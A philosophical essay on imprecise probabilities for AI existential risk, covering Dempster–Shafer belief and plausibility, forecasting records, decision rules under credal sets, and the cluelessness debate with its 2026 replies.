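A wide spread of expert opinion is different from an imprecise credence. Each expert may have one exact credence, in which case the range only shows how much the experts differ. A person who has never heard anyone else's estimate may still be unable to settle on a number. Learning that experts disagree gives us evidence to weigh, and we could respond by adopting a range, averaging their estimates or leaving our own credence unchanged.

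A confidence interval is different again, because it narrows as more people answer, even if no one learns anything more about AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the answers to the 2023 survey had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With 1,321 respondents, this gives a 95% confidence interval for the mean of roughly 15.0% to 17.4%, although the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. Asking a million more researchers would shrink the interval almost to a point.

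Kauk put the same question to 241 large language models and also asked for a 90% interval around each probability. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models mostly repeat what people have written, so their agreement is little evidence about the risk itself. It is also unclear what a 90% interval for a probability means here. For an untested coin, the interval could be for the coin's physical bias. For AI catastrophe, it might be for the credence one would reach after much more study. But anyone with a definite probability distribution over that later credence already has a precise credence today, which is the average of the distribution.

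In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni says that an imprecise credence is none of these things. The kind of suspended judgment Levi described may persist however long a person thinks. Comparing catastrophe with drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls shows the difference. Someone with a credence of exactly 0.1, however shaky, thinks catastrophe is as likely as drawing a red ball when ten of the balls are red, and less likely when eleven are. Someone whose credence runs from 0.01 to 0.5 can't say which is more likely, whether ten, eleven or forty of the balls are red.

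### Belief and Plausibility

Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026) that a single probability mixes two kinds of uncertainty. One is randomness, as in the roll of a die, and the other is ignorance, as when we don't know what is on its faces. For AI catastrophe, ignorance dominates, so Lohn wants experts to give three numbers that add up to one: C for their certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N for their certainty that there won't, and I for their ignorance. "Belief" in catastrophe is C, and its "Plausibility" is 1 − N, which is everything that the evidence against it leaves open. These measures come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1970s.

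Lohn's example is a six-sided die, and we have seen three of its sides. One has a star and two are blank, so the triplet [C, N, I] for rolling a star is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is 1/6 and Plausibility is 4/6. These limits are exact because the die must have at least one star and at most four.

Lohn calculates a single probability with the formula p = C/(C + N), which gives 1/3. In effect, this assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. Lohn also says that for a Bayesian, ignorance is effectively a uniform prior of 0.5. However, if we give each hidden side an even chance of having a star, the answer is 1/6 + (1/2 × 3/6) = 5/12. A third method starts with a uniform prior over the proportion of stars and updates it on the three visible sides, treating them as a random sample. Each hidden side then has a 2/5 chance of having a star, and the total probability is 11/30. All three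 methods use the same triplet, so the choice between their answers depends on an assumption about the hidden sides.

The formula causes more trouble when ignorance is nearly total. A triplet of [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] gives a probability of 0.25. If N falls from 0.003 to 0.001, Plausibility rises only from 0.997 to 0.999, but the probability doubles to 0.5. This supports Lohn's complaint about single numbers. It also means we can't infer what someone thinks of the evidence from their p(doom).

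Lohn applies the idea to a 2024 study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.25 and a sceptical group put it at 0.001. The two groups could still have the same Belief. If their triplets were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] respectively, they would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Nobody asked them whether this was the case, and the reasons they gave suggest that their Beliefs differed. The concerned group cited cases of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, which is evidence for catastrophe, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

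Results also vary widely when we combine experts' estimates. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, and asks how to treat the remaining 85% and 80%.

| The remaining 85% and 80% | Rule for conflicts | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ignorance | none needed | 0.32 | 1 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| All certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
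| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| As in the row above | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

If the remainder is ignorance, neither expert has evidence against catastrophe, and combining their evidence for it raises Belief. The weight that stays uncommitted is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so Belief is 0.32. If the experts instead assign the remainder to "no catastrophe", the weight on conflict between them is (0.15 × 0.8) + (0.85 × 0.2) = 0.29, and the weight on agreement that catastrophe will happen is only 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which leaves Belief at 0.03. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the 0.03 by the remaining 0.71, which gives a Belief of 0.042.

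We can read Belief and Plausibility as lower and upper probabilities for the die, but Lohn warns that this reading may not work after we combine conflicting sources. It can also fail when the sources don't conflict. In the first row of the table, one expert's triplet allows any probability from 0.15 to 1 and the other's allows any from 0.2 to 1. A probability of 0.25 is compatible with both, but the combined range starts at 0.32. The combined Belief is higher than either expert's because the rules treat the two assessments as independent pieces of evidence that reinforce each other.

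The figure of 0.042 is stranger because it is far below both experts' numbers. Lohn points out that Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. But it does so only if the starting credence is 1/2, which makes both 15% and 20% evidence against catastrophe. If both experts had instead started at 1%, and independent evidence had raised their credences to 15% and 20%, the theorem would give odds of (0.15/0.85) × (0.2/0.8) × 99, or about 4.4 to 1 in favour of catastrophe, which is a probability of 0.81. So in this example the rule for combining experts still contains an indifference prior. In practice, AI experts have read much of the same material, so their assessments are not independent. For such cases Lohn suggests a kind of geometric averaging, which keeps the combined Belief between the two experts' own figures.

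Lohn acknowledges that having several rules with such different results is an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility are no easier to elicit accurately than probabilities. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask how strong the evidence is on each side. Asking about the evidence seems worthwhile even if nobody combines the answers.

### Averaging over the range

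Someone with a range who needs a single number could take an average. For a range of 0.01 to 0.5, giving every value equal weight leads to 0.255. But people often compare small probabilities by their ratios, so that going from 1% to 2% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Equal weight for each doubling gives

(0.5 − 0.01)/ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ 0.125,

which is about half as much. Spreading the weight evenly over the logarithm of the odds, another common scale, gives about 0.149. We are back with the cube factory, this time dividing up probabilities instead of cubes. The result can also depend heavily on the ends. If the lower end is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the uniform average hardly changes, but the log-uniform one falls to about 0.08.

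DiGiovanni also objects more generally that adding exact weights would misdescribe a person's state of belief, because they have a credal set precisely because nothing determines which way of weighing the evidence is best. One answer is that most people find some members of the set more reasonable than others, and could use those impressions as weights. DiGiovanni replies that a gut feeling may identify the best single number without making that number better than the range. Intuition can also be systematically wrong in unfamiliar territory. For example, people are often overconfident about the stock market.

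### Precise but fragile

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis gives the example of someone who thinks the chance of rain tomorrow could be 0.05 or 0.7, but finds one of these more reasonable than the other. Combining such impressions into a single distribution represents them imperfectly, but Lewis thinks it is better than ignoring how reasonable each probability seems.

On this view, deep uncertainty is a precise credence that is fragile, meaning that more thought or evidence would probably change it. Suppose your p(doom) is 10%, and you expect that a month of study would leave you at 5% with probability 3/4 or at 25% with probability 1/4. These average 10%, so your present number is consistent, but you have a good reason to do the study. Opinions about AI do shift like this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes two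 surveys, a year apart, in which AI researchers' median date for a 50% chance of human-level machine performance moved from 2060 to 2047.

Lewis uses the same idea to explain Greaves's two kinds of cluelessness. No amount of thought would tell us whether a particular movement of the hand will cause a hurricane, so that uncertainty is resilient and we can ignore it. It is also very hard to judge whether economic growth is good for the distant future, but we could improve our guess, so the question is worth investigating. This explains well why people feel they should think harder about some questions, but it doesn't show that the credence is precise in the meantime, since a credal set could also change with more thought.

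The stronger argument for precision is the record of forecasters. In December 2017, after hardly any research, Lewis gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. None did. The forecast had a Brier score of 0.02, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. On other questions about politics and property prices, Lewis averaged about 0.23, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Rounding forecasts into a few broad bands makes them less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters. Someone who refused to give a number would have turned down good bets. Lewis argues that long-run questions involve the same sort of reasoning, with long chains of doubtful inferences and no obvious comparison class, so best guesses about them should also be better than nothing.

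DiGiovanni accepts the forecasting record but disputes what follows from it. Beating random guesses doesn't by itself refute imprecision, because declining to give a single number differs from picking one at random. To apply the record to AI, we would also need to know how far skill at geopolitical forecasting carries over to a world transformed by AI, and DiGiovanni thinks our credence about that should be imprecise too. The record also supports only as much precision as anyone has tested. Good forecasters may gain from distinguishing 10% from 15%, but no evidence shows that they gain from a third or fourth decimal place.

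Moderate imprecision can also build up. Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn, and our credence in each, given the ones before it, runs from 0.6 to 0.9. Our credence in the catastrophe then runs from about 0.08 to 0.59. Lewis can answer that a range this wide just shows what we lose by leaving out the weights, and DiGiovanni can reply that nobody knows the weights.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* concludes that the median forecast was mostly accurate for five benchmarks related to AI research. Three-quarters of these forecasters also gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Their record is more relevant here than Lewis's referendum, and is a reason to take their views on the pace of progress seriously. But predicting a benchmark score a year ahead requires only a small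 extrapolation from earlier scores, while forecasters have no earlier AI catastrophes on this scale to extrapolate from.

DiGiovanni's reply seems right about unprecedented events, but it doesn't establish how wide anyone's range should be. Lewis's record is still evidence against very wide ranges on ordinary questions, including many of the intermediate questions that a p(doom) depends on.

### Numbers for governments

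Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no estimate of existential risk from AI is reliable enough to guide public policy. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is past frequency, but we can't learn anything about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent system from the proposed comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution. The second is theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact, which nobody has observed, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency, but there is no such model for AI. The third is the forecaster's judgment, which we could trust only on the basis of a track record.

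They then argue that a track record can't show how well someone estimates the chance of rare disasters. Imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster had the better Brier score. Small errors near zero barely affect the score. Saying 1% when the true probability is 0.1% worsens the expected score by only 0.00016.

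This is a more serious problem for Lewis than anything in DiGiovanni's reply, but it applies only to small probabilities. Habitually saying 50% when the true probability is 10% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.32, which would soon show up in a forecaster's record. So the argument is strong against anyone who claims a proven ability to tell 0.1% from 1%, a distinction on which some of the dispute between superforecasters and AI experts depends. It is weaker against the larger disagreements, where the main difficulty is the lack of comparable events.

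Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens loses infinitely many points, so they say that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their estimates. But a forecaster with a precise credence gets the best expected score by reporting exactly that credence. The argument does work for someone whose range lies entirely below 1/2 and who wants the worst expected score in the range to be as good as possible. If forecasters are imprecise and cautious in this way, some of the single numbers in the surveys may be upper probabilities.

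Narayanan and Kapoor limit their conclusion to public policy. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as research or to companies using the results. But they argue that a government that burdens people, for example by restricting the release of open AI models, owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and that "an expert's gut feeling was 10%" doesn't qualify. So Lewis could be right about what a person should believe even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about policy. The 2026 panel updates the numbers but doesn't supply the missing frequencies or theory. Shendruk made much the same complaint about p(doom) in September 2026.

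A range has to be explained too. A minister who can't tell the public why the chance is 10% will also find it hard to explain why it is at least 1% and at most 50%. A wider range is easier to defend, but only the range from 0% to 100% needs no defence, and it rules nothing out.

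## Choosing between actions when probabilities are imprecise

Someone with a single credence function can rank acts by expected value, but a credal set gives a ranking for each function in it, and these rankings may conflict. *Should you go with your best guess?* uses a pause in AI development as an example. A pause could give safety researchers and governments time to prepare. It could also come too early for the research to be useful, or hold back only the developers who care about safety. Suppose our credence that a pause would lower the risk of existential catastrophe runs from 0.45 to 0.65. Let a campaign for a pause be worth +1 if a pause would lower the risk and −1 if it would raise it, and let doing nothing be worth 0. If a function assigns probability p to a pause lowering the risk, the campaign's expected value is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This runs from −0.1 to +0.3 across the set,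 so campaigning is better than doing nothing under some functions and worse under others.

### Three rules and their names

Under maximality, we prefer one act to another only if it has higher expected value on every probability function in the set, and we may choose any act unless we prefer an alternative to it. In the pause case, we may therefore campaign or do nothing. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits an act only if there is at least one function on which no alternative has higher expected value. Γ-maximin requires the act whose lowest expected value across the set is highest.

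The word "liberal" is confusing in this literature. Greaves uses "liberal criterion" for maximality, whereas *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) uses "liberal rule" for E-admissibility.

These two rules can differ only when there are three or more options. Suppose a donor must choose one of three things to fund, which are a campaign for a pause, a campaign against one (with the opposite payoffs), and a conference that has no effect on the risk and wastes resources worth 0.01.

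| Option | Expected value | Maximality permits it? | E-admissibility permits it? | Γ-maximin permits it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for a pause | −0.1 to +0.3 | yes | yes | no |
| Campaign against a pause | −0.3 to +0.1 | yes | yes | no |
| Conference | −0.01 | yes | no | yes |

The conference doesn't have the highest expected value on any probability function, because one of the campaigns always has an expected value of at least 0. But neither campaign beats it on every function, so maximality permits it. Mogensen admits that this is a drawback but thinks the other rules have worse ones. E-admissibility permits the conference when the only alternative is one of the campaigns but forbids it when both are available, so comparing acts two at a time can't settle which acts the rule permits. Under Γ-maximin, we act as if the worst estimate for each act were correct, which seems more pessimistic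 than rationality requires.

Mogensen also objects that E-admissibility rules out the common preferences in Ellsberg's urn. This objection is weaker, since each of Ellsberg's choices has only two options, and the two rules always agree when there are only two.

Greaves discusses two further criteria. The restrictive criterion permits an act only if no function ranks an alternative above it, so in the pause case it forbids both campaigning and doing nothing. The supervaluational criterion makes an act definitely permissible if every function ranks it best and definitely impermissible if none does. Otherwise it is indeterminate whether we may choose the act. Both acts in the pause case are indeterminate, so this criterion doesn't help anyone decide between them. Greaves still thinks it best explains the discomfort of complex cluelessness, because someone who knew that both acts were permissible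 could just pick one.

### Slightly better evidence

Suppose that part of our evidence for a pause is an open letter with nearly 34,000 signatures, and that the total then rises to 40,000. If our credence that a pause would lower the risk had been exactly 1/2, any further evidence for a pause would tip us towards campaigning. With a range of 0.45 to 0.65, further evidence may not be enough to do so. Suppose the new signatures are 1.1 times as likely if a pause would lower the risk as if it would raise it. Updating every function then moves the range to about 0.47 to 0.67. The campaign's expected value now runs from about −0.05 to +0.34, so maximality still permits either choice. For the expected value to be positive under every function, the signatures would have to be more than 1.22 times as likely if a pause would lower the risk.

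When imprecise probabilities leave two options unranked, a small improvement to one may not make it the better choice, whereas any improvement would break a tie. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. It also reduces the value of some research, since a person who can answer only the easier questions about an AI pause may be no closer to a decision. DiGiovanni suggests choosing among the permitted acts on other moral grounds, such as constraints on how we may treat people.

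### Turning down a sure gain

Adam Elga argued in 2010 that imprecise credences allow people to pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose our credence in some proposition H runs from 0.1 to 0.8, and we know in advance that someone will offer us two bets on H in quick succession.

| | If H is true | If H is false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | −$5 to +$12.50 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to +$10 |
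| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Maximality and E-admissibility both let us decline each bet when it comes, and therefore decline both, although accepting both guarantees $5. Someone who maximises expected value with a precise credence can't make this mistake, because they accept bet A if their credence in H is below 0.6 and bet B if it is above 0.4, and every credence meets at least one of these conditions.

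One reply is that we should judge plans as a whole. Declining both bets is worth $0 on every probability function and accepting both is worth $5, so maximality rules out the plan of declining both. But once we have declined bet A, only bet B is left, and maximality permits us to decline that too when we consider it on its own. The reply therefore works only if earlier choices can constrain later ones. As Mogensen points out, anyone who thinks it irrational to decline both must deny that a series of acts is rational whenever each act in it is. That seems a small concession, since most people accept that having started a plan can be a reason to finish it.

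Γ-maximin gives the right answer without this assumption if we reason backwards. Once we hold bet A, adding bet B raises our worst expected value from −$5 to +$5, so we would accept bet B. Without bet A, we would decline bet B. Accepting bet A therefore leads to $5 instead of nothing.

A related objection is that people who treat options as incomparable can be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off. In *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* (2026), DiGiovanni replies that this objection depends on assuming that only the options still ahead matter at each step, and that this assumption is much less plausible than the case for incomparability.

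### Bednets and wishes

Mogensen applies maximality to a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a wish to a critically ill child. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saves the life of a child under five for about $4,500. It seems obvious that a donor who cares only about doing the most good, impartially considered, should prefer the bednets. Mogensen's argument that they need not has four premises:

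1. On any reasonable probability function, nearly all of the difference in expected value between the donations comes from their possible long-run effects.
2. The evidence about those effects is so incomplete and conflicting that a rational donor has a credal set instead of a single function.
3. This set is wide enough for at least one function to give Make-A-Wish the higher expected value.
4. Maximality is the correct decision rule.

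The donor therefore doesn't prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. They don't prefer Make-A-Wish either, if other functions favour the bednets.

The first premise depends on how much is at stake in the far future. If extinction would prevent 10^15 future lives, raising its probability by 10^−15 is as bad in expectation as one death. Bednets might shift the probability by at least that much in either direction through their effects on population, the environment and the pace of invention. The evidence is mixed even on the more immediate effects. Some studies find that when fewer children die, births fall by a corresponding amount, while others find a smaller fall. The studies use different methods with different weaknesses, so it is hard to say which are right.

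The third premise is the hardest to establish. Mogensen concedes that he can't prove that a rational donor's credences must be so spread out, partly because nobody has a satisfactory theory of how wide a credal set should be. He relies on intuition and puts the burden of proof on those who disagree. His intuition is plausible if we accept the first premise, because rejecting the intuition means being confident about the direction of an extremely small effect on the probability of extinction. But someone who is confident that saving children tends to make societies more stable could reasonably exclude from their credal set every function on which the bednets do worse.

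Mogensen does not claim that the fourth premise is true either, only that we can't rule it out. It matters whether we replace maximality with E-admissibility when there are more than two charities. If bednets do harm by adding to an already excessive population, then paying for family planning might do more good than granting a wish. If there is always some alternative better than Make-A-Wish, then Make-A-Wish is like the conference, and E-admissibility forbids it. Mogensen is unsure whether there always is one, because apparently sensible programmes often fail or make things worse.

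He tentatively extends the argument to attempts to reduce the risk of extinction, including extinction from AI. Since nobody can observe their long-run results and intuition has a poor record where we can check it, he expects that impartial donors won't be rationally required to favour them. He says this needs further study. He is inclined to believe that the usual rankings in effective altruism are correct, but he lacks a decision theory that takes the long run seriously, doesn't play down our uncertainty and still supports those rankings.

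### When a wide p(doom) does not matter

A wide range for p(doom) isn't enough to establish Mogensen's conclusion. Suppose our credence in an AI catastrophe runs from 0.01 to 0.5, and that a safety measure would cut the risk by a tenth, whatever the risk is. If L is the loss from a catastrophe, the measure is worth 0.001L at the lowest probability and 0.05L at the highest. We prefer it whenever it costs less than 0.001L and has no other important effects. If it costs between 0.001L and 0.05L, it is worth its cost at some probabilities in the range but not at others. Narrowing the range would help only with these more expensive measures.

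The result changes if the measure might backfire. Suppose the measure would cut the risk by a tenth according to some functions in the set, and raise it by a fiftieth according to others. If the risk is 0.5, the measure is worth 0.05L on the first kind of function and −0.01L on the second. The comparison is indeterminate even if the measure is free and p(doom) is exactly 0.5.

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have argued that plausible amounts of imprecision don't undermine the case for work on AI risk. They wrote in 2021 that no reasonable credal set contains a probability function on which this work saves as little as 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. If they are right, the upper end of the range hardly matters, because the work does good in expectation on every function in the set. A donor then prefers it to any alternative that reliably does less good.

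### Consequences nobody has conceived of

DiGiovanni thinks this claim greatly understates how often such work might backfire. A series of posts in 2025 based the argument on unawareness, which means that we can describe many possible consequences only vaguely and haven't thought of others at all. The June 2026 restatement, *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments*, has three premises. First, to prefer one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an ideal version of ourselves, able to weigh every possible consequence, would assign the preferred act a higher expected value. Second, we have no such reason if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse. Third, our understanding of any act's total consequences is that coarse. It follows that we are never justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, although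 honesty, compassion and our other values can still guide us.

One of DiGiovanni's examples is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if their goals are bad. Suppose this research makes a future run by misaligned AI two percentage points less likely. One of those points goes to a future run by benevolent humans, 0.1 to one run by malevolent humans, and 0.9 to everything else. If the misaligned AI future has a value of 0.7, the malevolent one −0.2, the others 0 and the benevolent one b, the research is worth

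0.01b − (0.02 × 0.7) − (0.001 × 0.2) = 0.01b − 0.0142.

If b is 2, this comes to +0.0058. If b is 0.2, it is −0.0122, because every future that replaces the AI one is worse. The research can do harm even if the benevolent future is better than the AI one. If b is 1, the total is −0.0042, because only half of the two percentage points go to the benevolent future and nearly all the rest go to futures worth 0. So work that makes an AI takeover less likely could still do harm overall, but in this example only if the misaligned AI future is worth more than the average of the futures that replace it. Greaves and MacAskill could reply that no reasonable credal set includes a function on which that is true. DiGiovanni gives other ways the work could backfire, such as by making AI companies complacent, but it is still unclear which functions belong in the set, as it was for Mogensen.

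MacAskill and others have suggested that unknown consequences cancel out, because we have no idea whether they make an action better or worse. DiGiovanni replies that there is no exact symmetry, because discovering a new consequence should change what we expect of those still undiscovered. One could answer that we should then revise our estimate in whatever direction the discovery suggests. DiGiovanni responds that discoveries give us reasons to revise it in several directions, with no clear way to weigh them, which leaves us with complex cluelessness about consequences nobody has thought of.

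### Replies from August 2026

The Effective Altruism Forum ran a competition for replies to the unawareness argument, with a week of discussion in August 2026. It drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). None significantly changed the minds of the three judges, Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton. This is weak evidence against the replies, because two of the judges had published the arguments the essays criticized.

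Thornley's winning essay, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions* (2026), uses randomisation. In the earlier example, tossing a coin to choose between the two campaigns is worth exactly 0 on every function, which beats the conference's −0.01. If the donor can toss a coin, even maximality forbids the conference, so we are sometimes justified in preferring one act to another. Thornley recommends choosing an act that at least one function ranks above all other acts. This is a good objection to the conclusion that no preference is ever justified, but it leaves both campaigns permissible.

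It is also hard to apply to real choices. Thornley proposed ruling out acts by comparing them with close variants on either side, but conceded in the comments that this test doesn't work. Clifton called the argument "really neat" but wasn't persuaded, because an act that is best on one probability function can be terrible on another. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one function, while leaving to campaign for a pause might be best on another.

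Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, attacks maximality itself. If every function from 0.51 to 0.65 favours a campaign, adding a single function at 0.49 removes the preference completely. Vinding would instead measure how strongly the set favours one act over another. As Aldred and Tremlett report, one of his formulas takes the difference between the midpoints of their expected values and divides it by the sum of the half-widths of their ranges. For the pause campaign against doing nothing, this gives

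(0.1 − 0)/(0.2 + 0) = 0.5,

where anything above 1 would mean that every function favours the campaign.

This measure captures something that maximality leaves out, since a range of −0.1 to +0.3 seems more encouraging than one of −0.3 to +0.1. But the result depends heavily on the ends of the range. If the lowest credence were 0.35 instead of 0.45, the measure would fall from 0.5 to 0. Clifton's main objection is that the ends are hopelessly fuzzy in practice. Always following the measure in this example also amounts to maximising expected value with a credence of 0.55, the midpoint of the range. Anyone who rejected averaging as arbitrary would need a reason to accept the midpoint.

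The other second-placed essay, written under the name Impartial Partially, defends a version of "bracketing", which sets aside the consequences we are clueless about. We ask whether an act is better or worse for each person, ignore everyone for whom we can't tell, and add up the effects on the rest. Its appeal is that we help people for their own sakes rather than to increase a total. But DiGiovanni doubts that it would tell us what to do. Donating bednets seems good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and we can't tell which effects are larger.

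Another reply is that the unawareness argument proves too much, because every decision has some consequences we are unaware of. Ben West's *Unawareness as a computational constraint* treats unawareness as unfinished thinking. We often have the relevant facts but haven't combined them, so our estimates are what a limited reasoner has worked out so far. DiGiovanni accepts that everyday choices involve unawareness, but says they don't depend on arbitrary ways of filling in the details. For example, no plausible way of filling them in makes it safer to wander blindly into the road than to use the pavement.

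It is harder to say where the clarity of everyday choices ends. In *The Train to Arbitraryland*, Jim Buhler suggests starting with a button that would certainly cause a catastrophe, where the right choice is clear, and then adding uncertainties and ways to backfire one at a time. Buhler doesn't claim to find a real choice that stays clear, but this method tests DiGiovanni's third premise better than general intuitions about the far future do. For a particular AI safety measure, we can at least ask which added uncertainty would first make us unable to compare it with doing nothing, and whether we have any evidence about that uncertainty.
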